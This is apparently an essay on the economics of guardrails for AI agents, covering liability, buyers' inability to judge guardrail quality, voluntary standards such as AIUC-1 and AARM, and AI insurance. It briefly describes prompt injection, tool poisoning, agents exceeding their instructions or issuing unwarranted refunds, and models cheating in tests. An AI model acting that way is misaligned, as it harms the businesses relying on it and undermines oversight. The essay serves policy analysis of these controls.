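Suppose the retailer's agent has a 4% chance each year of leaking addresses and causing its customers $400,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.04 × $400,000, or $16,000 a year. A rule that blocks emails containing customer records, if it stopped three-quarters of that harm, would prevent $12,000 of it a year. A retailer that refused to spend $5,000 on the rule would look careless. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why leaving out a cheap, simple rule would be harder to excuse than leaving out an expensive product that catches little.

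Following common practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners hadn't adopted radios either, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse. A court might likewise hold a retailer liable for failing to set a basic limit on the refunds its AI agent can issue, even if the retailer's competitors are still testing guardrails.

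Owning a guardrail does little to show that a company was careful if the harmful action never passed through it, or if the company left it in a mode that only records attacks. Approvals that staff give without thinking also show little care. In research funded by Microsoft, Reed and colleagues say a regulated company must prevent such approvals through training and procedures. They would hold that company primarily responsible, but would also hold other companies in the chain responsible according to what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the retailer, useful evidence would be a record of the risks it considered, the rules it chose and how it tested those rules.

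Ignoring alerts can count against a company in court. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, banks that had to reissue cards sued it for negligence. They alleged that Target had disabled a security feature and failed to act on warnings as the attack began. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claim continue, finding it plausible that Target's conduct had caused the banks foreseeable harm. Target later settled, so no trial established whether the allegations were true. California now makes a similar accusation against OpenAI.

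An ignored alert wouldn't prove carelessness by itself. When attacks are rare, most of a control's alarms can be false, and a sensible employee would dismiss those. A court would probably look at how the company sorted its alerts and whether this one stood out. A retailer would have a reasonable defence if its staff reviewed a sample each day and recorded why they dismissed each alert. But 30 unopened warnings about the same customer would be strong evidence against it.

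## How a buyer can tell a good guardrail from a poor one

A retailer that wants to show reasonable care needs a guardrail that works, but it usually can't tell which ones do. *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, uses used cars to explain how this kind of ignorance can harm a market. Sellers know whether their cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer even less.

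Suppose a good guardrail is worth $100,000 a year to the retailer and costs its vendor $70,000 to provide, while a poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the products are good and the retailer can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value, $60,000. The good vendor would lose $10,000 on each sale, so it leaves the market or spends less on quality. Once the retailer realises that only poor products remain, it will pay no more than $20,000. The retailer would have paid $80,000 for a product it knew to be good, and the good vendor would have made a $10,000 profit.

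A quiet month may mean that the guardrail is good or that nobody attacked. Suppose a retailer faces one serious attack a year on average, at random times. With a guardrail that stops 95% of attacks, it has about a 95% chance of getting through the year unharmed. With one that stops only half, the chance is still 61%, and with no guardrail it is 37%. A buyer can't work out how good the guardrail is from its own log, because the log omits whatever bypassed it.

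The comparison with used cars is inexact because a car's owner has driven it, while a guardrail vendor may not know how its product will do against next year's attacks on a particular retailer. When neither the vendor nor the buyer knows how good a product is, good vendors have less reason to leave the market, but they also can't charge more for being better. The market hasn't collapsed either, since investors put $100 million into HiddenLayer in September 2026.

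Akerlof described some remedies for markets where buyers can't judge quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Guardrail vendors usually guarantee only a repair or a partial refund of fees. Brand names help a little, but a company's record of detecting computer viruses is weak evidence that it can detect when an AI agent issues a refund it shouldn't.

Buyers' confidence in their own controls is a poor guide too. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA, the security company that paid for the survey, suggests that the confident companies may have invested after an incident, or may have less control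 than they think. Companies that can find their agents may also notice more of the incidents. Whatever the reason, an insurer or customer learns little from a confident answer on a form.

### Five voluntary standards

Several organisations have written standards that could supply some of the missing information. All five in the table are voluntary, although a large customer can require one in a contract.

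| Standard | Who writes it | What it examines | Does it test performance? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists for agents and MCP | A software-security non-profit | Common risks | No | Agent list published in December 2025; MCP list begun in 2025 |
| US government guidance on agents | NIST, a federal standards agency, with others | Incidents, identity and types of attack | No | Incident practices published; attack terminology in draft |
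| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies | How an organisation manages AI | No, mainly procedures and records | In use, with accredited auditors |
| AIUC-1 | A startup that also arranges insurance | A particular agent | Yes, in part | In use, with several certified companies |
| AARM | A security researcher, now with an industry group | A runtime guardrail's design | Mostly documents | In use, with a few products approved |

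OWASP's list for agents covers ten risks, such as an attacker changing an agent's goal or an agent misusing its tools. Its list for MCP includes exposed access tokens and hidden instructions in tool descriptions. Both lists help a buyer decide what to ask, but OWASP doesn't certify products. A vendor can match a feature to each of the ten risks without showing that any feature works. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the industry had plenty of threat lists but lacked a specification of what a runtime control must do.

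The US government's work comes mainly from a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched an initiative on agents. Its three aims are industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered agencies to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the change at NASA.

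In October the centre and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to deployers. One practice is to validate and secure the monitors themselves, which is good advice for anyone who relies on a guardrail. NIST is also publishing a series on agents' identities, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

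NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), published on 9 November and open for comments until 18 December, is the draft most relevant to testing. It classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. Using the same names for attacks makes it easier for laboratories to compare results, but the draft doesn't score any product. The centre's leadership may also change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials.

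ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have policies for AI, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and review the results. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that certification covers how a company manages AI, not how its agents behave. Two certified guardrail vendors could sell classifiers with very different miss rates.

### A certificate for agents

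The AIUC-1 certificate comes closest to a performance test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. An audit firm collects evidence each year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. According to CFO Dive, a product from the accounting firm KPMG went through more than 900 tests, including tests for prompt injection, and showed no critical or major vulnerabilities. The coding companies Cursor and Lovable have also earned the certificate.

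Established bodies have since supported AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added it to its public registry of security assessments in June. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants launched a joint review with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used audit of a supplier's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

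The certificate would help the retailer choose a finished customer-service agent, but would be less useful for choosing a separate guardrail because it applies to an agent together with its controls. A good result could come from a cautious model, a strict harness or a well-chosen guardrail.

Zeltser, a security executive, also warns that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social harm. He advises buyers to check which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. These checks are especially important for the retailer if the certified agent could only answer questions and the one on sale can also issue refunds.

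### A specification for runtime guardrails

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is the only one of the five written specifically for runtime guardrails. Errico (2026) proposed it in February while working at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Vanta gave the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance in April.

The basic tier has six requirements, which Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, describes. The guardrail must:

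1. intercept an action before it takes effect;
2. keep a record of the session, including the user's request, earlier actions and tool results;
3. judge the action against both written rules and what the user asked for;
4. be able to allow, deny or modify the action, ask a person, or defer the decision until it has more information;
5. produce a signed receipt that would reveal any later tampering;
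6. link the action to an identity.

A higher tier adds tracking of an agent's drift from its original task, standard exports of activity records, and credentials with as few permissions as possible.

In the case of the $4,000 refund, a guardrail that met these requirements could defer the payment because the session would include the agent's search of the warehouse record and the missing entry. The receipt would later show who or what released the payment. A control can also use an agent platform's own hooks, but only if they run before the action takes effect. Claude Cowork's event stream wouldn't be enough, because it reports actions after they happen.

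Vendors award themselves the "AARM Aligned" label, but they must pass a review to be labelled "AARM Conformant". Errico at first interviewed vendors himself, but an AI agent now conducts the interview, which takes about an hour. Vendors must support every "yes" with a screenshot or document, and people in the AARM working group make the final decision. Vendors must also have paying customers and a recognised security certificate, and commit to continued benchmarking.

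This is much better than self-declaration, but it is still mainly a review of documents. A vendor could show that its product intercepts every refund call and signs every receipt, and still sell a classifier that misses half of all attacks. At the end of April, 42 companies were on AARM's list and three (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal) had reached "Conformant". Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway had also passed. The Cloud Security Alliance has also drafted a paper, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, on fitting AARM into its wider scheme for governing agents, and took comments until 10 July.

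### The missing common test

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they tell users about their own uncertainty. It suggested that NIST and industry groups maintain shared benchmarks.

Three partial answers have appeared since, but none is the benchmark that Anthropic asked standards bodies to maintain. PromptArmor's FrontierBreach compares prompt injection against models from several labs. Gray Swan's December tracker tests many agents with the same method, but it measures cheating. Both companies sell security products or evaluations. NIST's November draft defines shared terms but does not include a test.

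Such a benchmark would be hard to design. If the questions are public, vendors can tune their products to them, and if the attacks never change, a good score soon becomes a poor measure of protection against current attackers. A guardrail's score also depends on the agent, the rules and the connections around it. A policy engine with a well-written refund rule might stop every bad refund in the test but stop none at a retailer that leaves the rule out.

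A retailer can run a smaller test of its own by connecting each guardrail to a copy of its refund system, sending it false claims and hidden instructions, and counting how many get through. More attempts make the result more reliable. If a guardrail stops all 20 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If it stops all 300, that upper limit falls to 1%. Both figures use a 95% confidence level and assume that real attacks resemble the test ones. The retailer should also run the guardrail on ordinary requests, in a mode that only records its decisions, to see how many it would wrongly block, since a product that blocks everything would also stop every attack.

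A test like this costs money, and the next buyer can't use the results if the vendor's contract forbids publishing them, as CrowdStrike's does.

### How an insurer could price an agent

An insurer has a strong reason to find out which controls work, because it pays when they fail. In simplified form, its price is:

premium = chance of a loss × size of the loss × (1 + margin for expenses and profit)

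In the earlier example of leaked addresses, the expected harm was $16,000 a year, so with a 40% margin the premium would be $22,400. The rule against emailing customer records costs $5,000 and would cut the premium by three-quarters, to $5,600, saving the retailer $11,800 overall. The retailer could then use the insurer's discount to help judge the rule's value, instead of relying only on its own estimate.

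This works only if the insurer can check that the rule exists and is switched on. If half of all retailers have the rule and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone the average, $14,000. Retailers with the rule then pay $8,400 too much and may go without insurance, which pushes the price for the others towards $22,400. Akerlof made this argument about insurance as well as cars. A retailer might also take out a policy and then switch the rule off because it annoys customers.

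The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, considers this the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether they have the controls they claim. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate losses. And because many companies use the same few models, one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally pay claims using premiums from customers who haven't had losses, but that fails if most customers have losses in the same week.

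### Policies and exclusions

Some insurers cover AI agents. Armilla AI (2026) offers a liability policy that includes autonomous agents, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation and backing from the Lloyd's insurance market. The voice-software company ElevenLabs has a policy covering what its agents do when its customers use them. The policy depends on AIUC-1 certification, which involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that CFC extended this cover to intellectual property in September.

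The limits on these policies are far below the largest claims. CSIS puts the top limits for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement. For a retailer worried about $400,000 of refunds, the policy's wording is a bigger problem than its limit.

Other insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe "Absolute AI Exclusions", which remove any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. The insurer Berkley has applied them to policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports that three standard generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance took effect in January 2026. They come from the Insurance Services Office,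 an American company that drafts policy wording.

CSIS counts more than 60 property and liability insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers with approval may add the exclusion at renewal but don't have to, so these figures don't show how many customers have already lost cover.

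Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and similar events, has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) finds that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE, for instance, still covers a conventional cyber incident that AI helped to cause.

The retailer's 1,000 bad refunds could fall outside such a policy because nobody broke in or stole a password. The agent used access the retailer had given it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, calls losses without a conventional attacker "the harder cases", and some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. Liability insurance may not help either, since it normally covers claims by other people, not money the policyholder gave away. The retailer would have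 to ask about this before signing. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises companies to check their policies for gaps and for exclusions added at renewal.

### Is there a discount for a guardrail?

Applicants for cover from Beazley must already answer structured questions about AI governance, according to CSIS. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some insurers are considering basing prices on a company's specific controls. In IT Brew (2025), Diana Kelley named runtime guardrails among the controls that insurers would probably want, though she is the security chief of Noma Security, which sells them.

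Evidence that an insurer charges less to companies that use a particular runtime guardrail is much harder to find. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* offers a discount to customers of a product that measures a company's exposure to AI risk. The product monitors the company's AI use and compliance but does not stop an agent's actions. An insurer may reasonably value the better information, but the discount gives the retailer no reason to choose a better guardrail.

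The ElevenLabs policy comes closer, because the company had to pass tests to get it. But a pass-or-fail condition gives a company little reason to improve once it has passed. Dawson and Wahl (2026) argue in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* for basing insurance on test results and other evidence, so that safer companies benefit financially. They write for Armilla, which sells such insurance. Their proposal would strengthen the incentive if the insurer measured how often a control failed and set the premium accordingly. That would require a common test, which the industry lacks, and a record of claims, which will take years to build. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' controls.

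### When sellers write the standards

Noma was among the first companies to reach "AARM Conformant" status. One of its executives praised the AARM specification because it "formalizes the architectural model we've been building Noma around". That could mean Noma had the right design early, or that AARM mostly describes what vendors already sell.

AARM's treatment of different designs partly supports both readings. A control in the operating system's kernel can't conform by itself, which is technically reasonable because it can't read the contents of a tool call. But Errico mentions no similar restriction on gateways, even though Toyoda and colleagues found that their coverage is narrow. Requiring vendors to publish their coverage would be very useful to customers, though awkward for many of the companies on AARM's list.

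AIUC has a more obvious conflict of interest. It writes AIUC-1, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also has links to Anthropic, whose models run many agents. KPMG describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) lists the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors.

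AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if the agents they certified caused losses. Fire insurers, who had good reason to want fewer fires, set a precedent by founding the body that writes many of America's fire-safety codes. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. It also receives its income from certificates long before many of the claims would arrive. In its favour, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that reviewers should be functionally independent and that rules need not prescribe a particular certification.

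The general argument for involving vendors in writing standards is that they have the necessary knowledge. They see attacks on many customers, and Invariant Labs identified tool poisoning while it was still a small startup. Errico points to the FIDO Alliance, in which technology companies and their customers developed standards for logging in without passwords. A committee without vendors might write requirements that no working product could meet. NIST partly accepts this argument, since it wants industry to lead the development of agent standards. However, companies with staff to spare have an advantage in that process, and a small retailer is unlikely to take part. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that those who took part early might shape the standards before they affected purchasing rules and supervision.

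Vendors' knowledge justifies letting them help write the requirements, but not letting them grade the results. AIUC-1's consortium includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies, which gives buyers some say in its requirements, but AIUC still runs the tests. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and that NIST collect incident reports so that insurers can estimate losses. AARM could have an outside laboratory attack each product before approving it, without waiting for a government to act. Waibl and colleagues' comparison of screening systems suggests that outside testing is practical.

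## Does buying guardrails weaken the incentive to build safer agents?

Better tests would help the retailer choose a guardrail, but they wouldn't make the agent behind it safer and could even make it less safe. The more harm guardrails prevent, the less a lab can achieve by improving its model, and the less its customers may be willing to pay for it. Economists studied this kind of problem in car accidents and computer security long before companies sold AI agents.

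### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. As Posner recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider", also called the least-cost avoider, and making that party responsible. If a lab could prevent a $1,000 loss for $100 and a retailer could prevent it for $200, the lab should pay to prevent it instead of the retailer.

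With agents, the least-cost avoider depends on what went wrong. The retailer could have stopped the $4,000 refund by adding one line to its policy, and the lab had no way of knowing that the line was missing. But if a model obeys instructions hidden in customers' letters, one improvement at the lab protects every company that uses the model. Without it, each company would need its own classifier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about companies that develop the most advanced AI, reports a growing consensus among scholars that developers are the least-cost avoiders, not users or operators. The paper doesn't defend that view, and it mentions "a range of caveats", which should include cases like the missing refund rule.

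The party that should act may have no reason to. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A party spends x on care, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident would do harm h. The total expected cost is:

x + p(x)h

A party that has to pay for the harm bears this whole sum, so it keeps spending on care as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. If it doesn't have to pay for the harm, it bears only x, its spending on care, and minimizes its costs by spending nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies this reasoning to the companies behind an AI agent and concludes that any company not exposed to the losses will invest too little.

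Holding several parties responsible doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between two barges. If neither knows what prevention would cost the other, neither can predict which of them a court will blame. Each party's care also lowers the other's chance of having to pay, so neither gets the full benefit of its own spending. Both therefore spend too little. A retailer has the same difficulty, because it can't tell what it would cost a lab to make a model resist an attack. However, the paper assumes that the parties can't make an agreement in advance, whereas a lab and a retailer do have a contract, which the lab usually writes.

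Ross Anderson found the same problem in computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits Anderson's general warning to expect trouble when the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers if it fails.

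Anderson also explained why software companies often release products with weak security. Releasing early attracts customers and outside developers, and strict security makes those developers' work harder. Once customers have built their business around a product, leaving is expensive. Labs face similar pressures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, and that the incentive to invest is weakest when harm is spread widely, delayed or hard to trace.

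### An example with 100 deployers

Suppose 100 companies use the same lab's agent. Each has a 10% chance of a $500,000 accident this year, so the expected loss is $50,000 per company and $5 million in total. The lab could spend $1 million to fix a weakness in its model, which would halve the chance of an accident. Each company could also pay $20,000 for a guardrail that removes 60% of whatever risk remains.

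| Who acts | Lab's fix | Guardrails | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| The lab | $1 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| The deployers | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Both | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million | $4 million |

The total cost is lowest if the lab makes the fix and nobody buys a guardrail. After the fix, each deployer's expected loss is $25,000. A guardrail would save 60% of that, or $15,000, which is less than its price.

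However, if the lab bears none of the losses and can't charge for the fix, it has no reason to spend $1 million, so it doesn't. Each deployer then buys a $20,000 guardrail because it would save $30,000. The total is $4 million, $500,000 more than necessary.

The guardrails also make the fix less valuable. Before anyone bought one, the fix would have saved $2.5 million. With guardrails in place, it would halve the remaining $2 million of losses, saving only the $1 million it costs. If the fix removes a share f of the risk and the guardrails remove a share g of what is left, the fix saves:

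$5 million × f × (1 − g)

If the guardrails removed 90% of the risk, the fix would save only $250,000.

This calculation assumes that deployers keep their guardrails after the fix. If they could cancel them, each would save the $20,000 fee while its expected loss rose from $20,000 to $25,000, leaving it $15,000 better off. The fix would then be worth $1.5 million to the 100 deployers combined, which is enough to justify it but $1 million less than it would be worth if guardrails didn't exist.

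In this example, the lab would have done nothing even without guardrails, because it bore none of the losses. The total cost would then have been $5 million. Guardrails save the deployers $1 million until someone gives the lab a reason to act.

This saving depends on the guardrail being as good as buyers think. If it removed only 20% of the risk but buyers believed it removed 60%, they would spend $2 million and still lose $4 million. The total cost of $6 million would be higher than if nobody had acted, and the deployers would have less reason to complain to the lab. This is a realistic danger because guardrail buyers often can't judge quality, like the used-car buyers in Akerlof's paper.

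### When the lab's work makes guardrails more effective

The fix and the guardrails are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. Some of a lab's other work is a complement, which makes guardrails more useful. Suppose the lab spends $500,000 on clear logs, hooks that run before every action and a separate identity for each agent. None of these prevents an accident by itself, but together they let a guardrail check more actions and remove 90% of the risk instead of 60%. The total cost is then:

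$0.5 million for the lab's work + $2 million for guardrails + $0.5 million in losses = $3 million

This is cheaper than the fix alone, and it reverses the effect on the lab's incentive. The work saves each deployer that has a guardrail $15,000, so it is worth $1.5 million if all 100 have one, $750,000 if half do, and nothing if none do. A lab that can charge for this work therefore has more reason to do it as the guardrail market grows. But a lab that sells its own guardrail might prefer to keep the best hooks for itself.

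The effect also depends on the kind of guardrail. A classifier that looks for hidden instructions competes directly with the lab's work, because better training could do the same job. The lab can't do the job of a rule that requires a logged return, because it doesn't have the retailer's warehouse records. Buying that rule therefore does much less to weaken the lab's incentive to improve the model.

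Outside vendors can also help labs by finding weaknesses, as Invariant Labs did when it discovered tool poisoning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a deployer that checks its agents carefully pays the full cost itself, while everyone else benefits from the tools and safety knowledge it produces. Deployers may therefore check their agents too little, for the same reason that labs don't do enough to fix weaknesses.

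### Customers who switch, and labs that share the loss

A lab that bears no losses may still make the fix to attract customers. Shavell notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller the right incentive even without liability.

In the example, a company that couldn't buy guardrails would pay up to $25,000 more for the safer model, so a rival lab could cover a $1 million fix with 40 customers. If the companies had guardrails they could cancel, each would pay up to $15,000 more, and the rival would need 67 customers. If they couldn't cancel, each would pay only up to $10,000 more, and the rival would need all 100. Guardrails therefore weaken competition on safety but don't necessarily end it.

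Guardrails could also strengthen the incentive to build safer agents, because a retailer that keeps its rules in a third-party guardrail can more easily switch to a lab with a safer model. But the retailer still needs reliable evidence of which model is safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a more detailed model with one lab and several competing firms. The lab's safety work benefits every firm, and the lab recovers some of the cost through its fees. But it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little even when the firms would together be willing to pay for more. In the earlier example, if the lab could collect only half of the $1.5 million the deployers would gain from the fix, it would receive $750,000 and wouldn't spend $1 million on the fix.

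In Tsoy's model, when safety work becomes cheaper for the firms, the lab spends the same amount or less on safety, but total safety stays the same or improves. The 100 deployers fit this pattern, since their expected losses are lower with guardrails alone ($2 million) than with the fix alone ($2.5 million), although they pay more for protection. However, the firms in the model improve safety through extra training, not by buying guardrails, and the model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also has only one lab, so it can't show what happens when customers switch labs.

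The table below shows the less obvious effect of making the lab pay a share of each loss. The lab first decides whether to make the fix, and the deployers then decide whether to buy guardrails. The lab's fees stay the same.

| Lab's share of each loss | Does the lab make the fix? | Do deployers buy guardrails? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Yes | $4 million |
| 35% | No | No | $5 million |
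| 50% | Yes | No | $3.5 million |

If the lab bears 35% of the loss, the fix saves it only $875,000, which is less than the $1 million cost. The deployer bears the other 65% of its loss, so a guardrail saves it $19,500, slightly less than the price. The lab therefore doesn't make the fix, the deployer doesn't buy a guardrail, and the total cost is higher than when the lab paid nothing. At 50%, the fix saves the lab $1.25 million, so the lab makes it. A modest increase in a lab's liability can therefore make the outcome worse, even when a larger increase would improve it.

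### What happened with antivirus software

Antivirus software is a useful precedent because outside companies built a large business protecting Windows, even though Microsoft could have built more protection into Windows itself.

For years, Microsoft did little to secure Windows. Anderson observed that Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security support, which he attributed to Microsoft's need to attract developers rather than to the existence of antivirus companies. *An Antitrust Tying Analysis of Microsoft's Security Software Products* (Schneider, 2006) cites a description of Windows XP's first firewall as "barely usable". Microsoft replaced it in August 2004, but the new version still lacked outgoing traffic filtering, which helps stop an infected computer from spreading a virus.

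By then, the security company Symantec was making about $1 billion a year from consumer antivirus software. Microsoft had bought GeCAD, a small Romanian antivirus company, in 2003, and over the winter of 2004–05 it announced deals for two more security companies, Giant and Sybari. Microsoft told the technology magazine eWEEK that it was entering the market because some of its customers remained unprotected.

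Rivals objected. eWEEK's *Is Microsoft Security Pricing Predatory?* quotes the president of one antivirus company accusing Microsoft of "ruthless, Standard Oil-style pricing". Schneider feared that competitors would leave the market and that users would end up less secure.

The market for third-party antivirus software survived. Microsoft later built its own antivirus program, Defender, into Windows 10 and said it also worked with more than 80 independent vendors. Defender leaves protection to the customer's chosen antivirus program while that program is active and up to date.

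Defender has also improved. According to AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?*, the gap between Defender and outside products is much smaller than it was ten years ago. In a March 2026 test with 10,000 samples, Defender was among the leading products when online, but offline it detected 89.2% of the samples, while several rivals detected 98.6%. AV-Comparatives tests security products, so it benefits when customers have several to choose from.

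This history fits both accounts of how an outside market affects the platform's owner. Antivirus companies may have protected enough users to let Microsoft neglect security for years. Or their success may have shown Microsoft that customers would pay for protection, and some of them became companies Microsoft could buy. Among other explanations, more home users were getting permanent internet connections, which made firewalls more important regardless of what Symantec sold.

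Microsoft's later business suggests another danger, that a platform's owner can profit from selling protection separately. In Schneier on Security's *Microsoft and Security Incentives*, A. J. Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, says the US government had to drag Microsoft "kicking and screaming" to provide logs by default. Microsoft was then earning about $20 billion a year from security services. A lab that sold good logs or stronger checks as expensive extras would have a similar reason to keep its basic product weak.

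The comparison with agents fails in several ways. Windows dominated personal computers, while a company choosing an agent can compare several labs. One antivirus product can serve millions of customers without knowing much about them because the same virus is unwelcome on every computer, whereas a refund issued by an agent may be right for one retailer and wrong for another. Antivirus software also ran on the customer's own machine, but many agents run on a lab's servers, where the lab can block outside controls completely. Finally, an agent can cause a loss by making a bad decision, without any attacker. A lab may find it harder to blame someone else for that than Microsoft did for a virus.

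### What labs did as the guardrail market grew

Labs have improved their built-in protection while investors and larger companies have invested heavily in guardrail vendors. Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's auto mode, OpenAI added an automatic review to Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests. These improvements are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that labs will stop trying once customers can buy protection elsewhere.

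One of Anthropic's changes looks like the complementary work in the example. Anthropic probably offered the live record of Claude Cowork's tool calls partly because customers wanted outside monitoring, though the record arrives too late for a guardrail to block anything.

Other evidence suggests that developers are neglecting safety. When told of flaws, some AI vendors accepted responsibility only for the model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs at a time when customers had dozens of guardrails to choose from.

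This evidence isn't enough to tell which of the two accounts is right. Nobody knows how much the labs would have spent on safety without a guardrail market. The labs also had other reasons to improve, since they compete for business customers, use their own agents and want to avoid accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Their different records may reflect their own priorities more than anything the guardrail vendors did.

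The guardrail market may also be too small to have had much effect on labs' incentives yet, since guardrails account for only a tiny share of what companies spend on agents. If few customers had effective guardrails, most of the potential losses remained, and a safer model kept most of its value. The effect could grow if spending on guardrails rises as Gartner forecasts.

### Making labs share the liability

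If the problem is that labs don't bear the losses, the most direct remedy is to make them pay a share. Schneier on Security's *Information Security and Externalities* argues for dividing liability for software attacks among the parties involved, instead of putting it all on the software maker or the network operator. Labs' current contracts usually cap what they owe, so dividing liability this way would require new legislation or customers with enough bargaining power to change the terms.

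The size of the share matters, as the 35% case shows. A rule based on fault could avoid that problem by making a lab pay all the losses if it had failed to make a fix that was clearly worth its cost, and otherwise leaving the losses with the deployers. In the example, the lab would spend $1 million to avoid a possible bill of $5 million. The deployers would bear the remaining $2.5 million and wouldn't need guardrails, so the total would be $3.5 million.

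A court would have difficulty establishing what fix was available, what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Making labs pay whether or not they were at fault would be simpler, but a fully compensated retailer would have little reason to set a sensible refund limit. Shavell's answer to this kind of problem is to let the defendant refuse to pay if the victim was careless. The retailer would then have to write the rule about logged returns before it could claim anything from the lab.

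Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Still, Posner points to research showing that liability for negligence reduces accidents. It is less clear that liability would change much between a lab and its business customers, because the lab could raise its fees to cover the cost. When Tsoy extends the model to make the lab liable, the results are similar.

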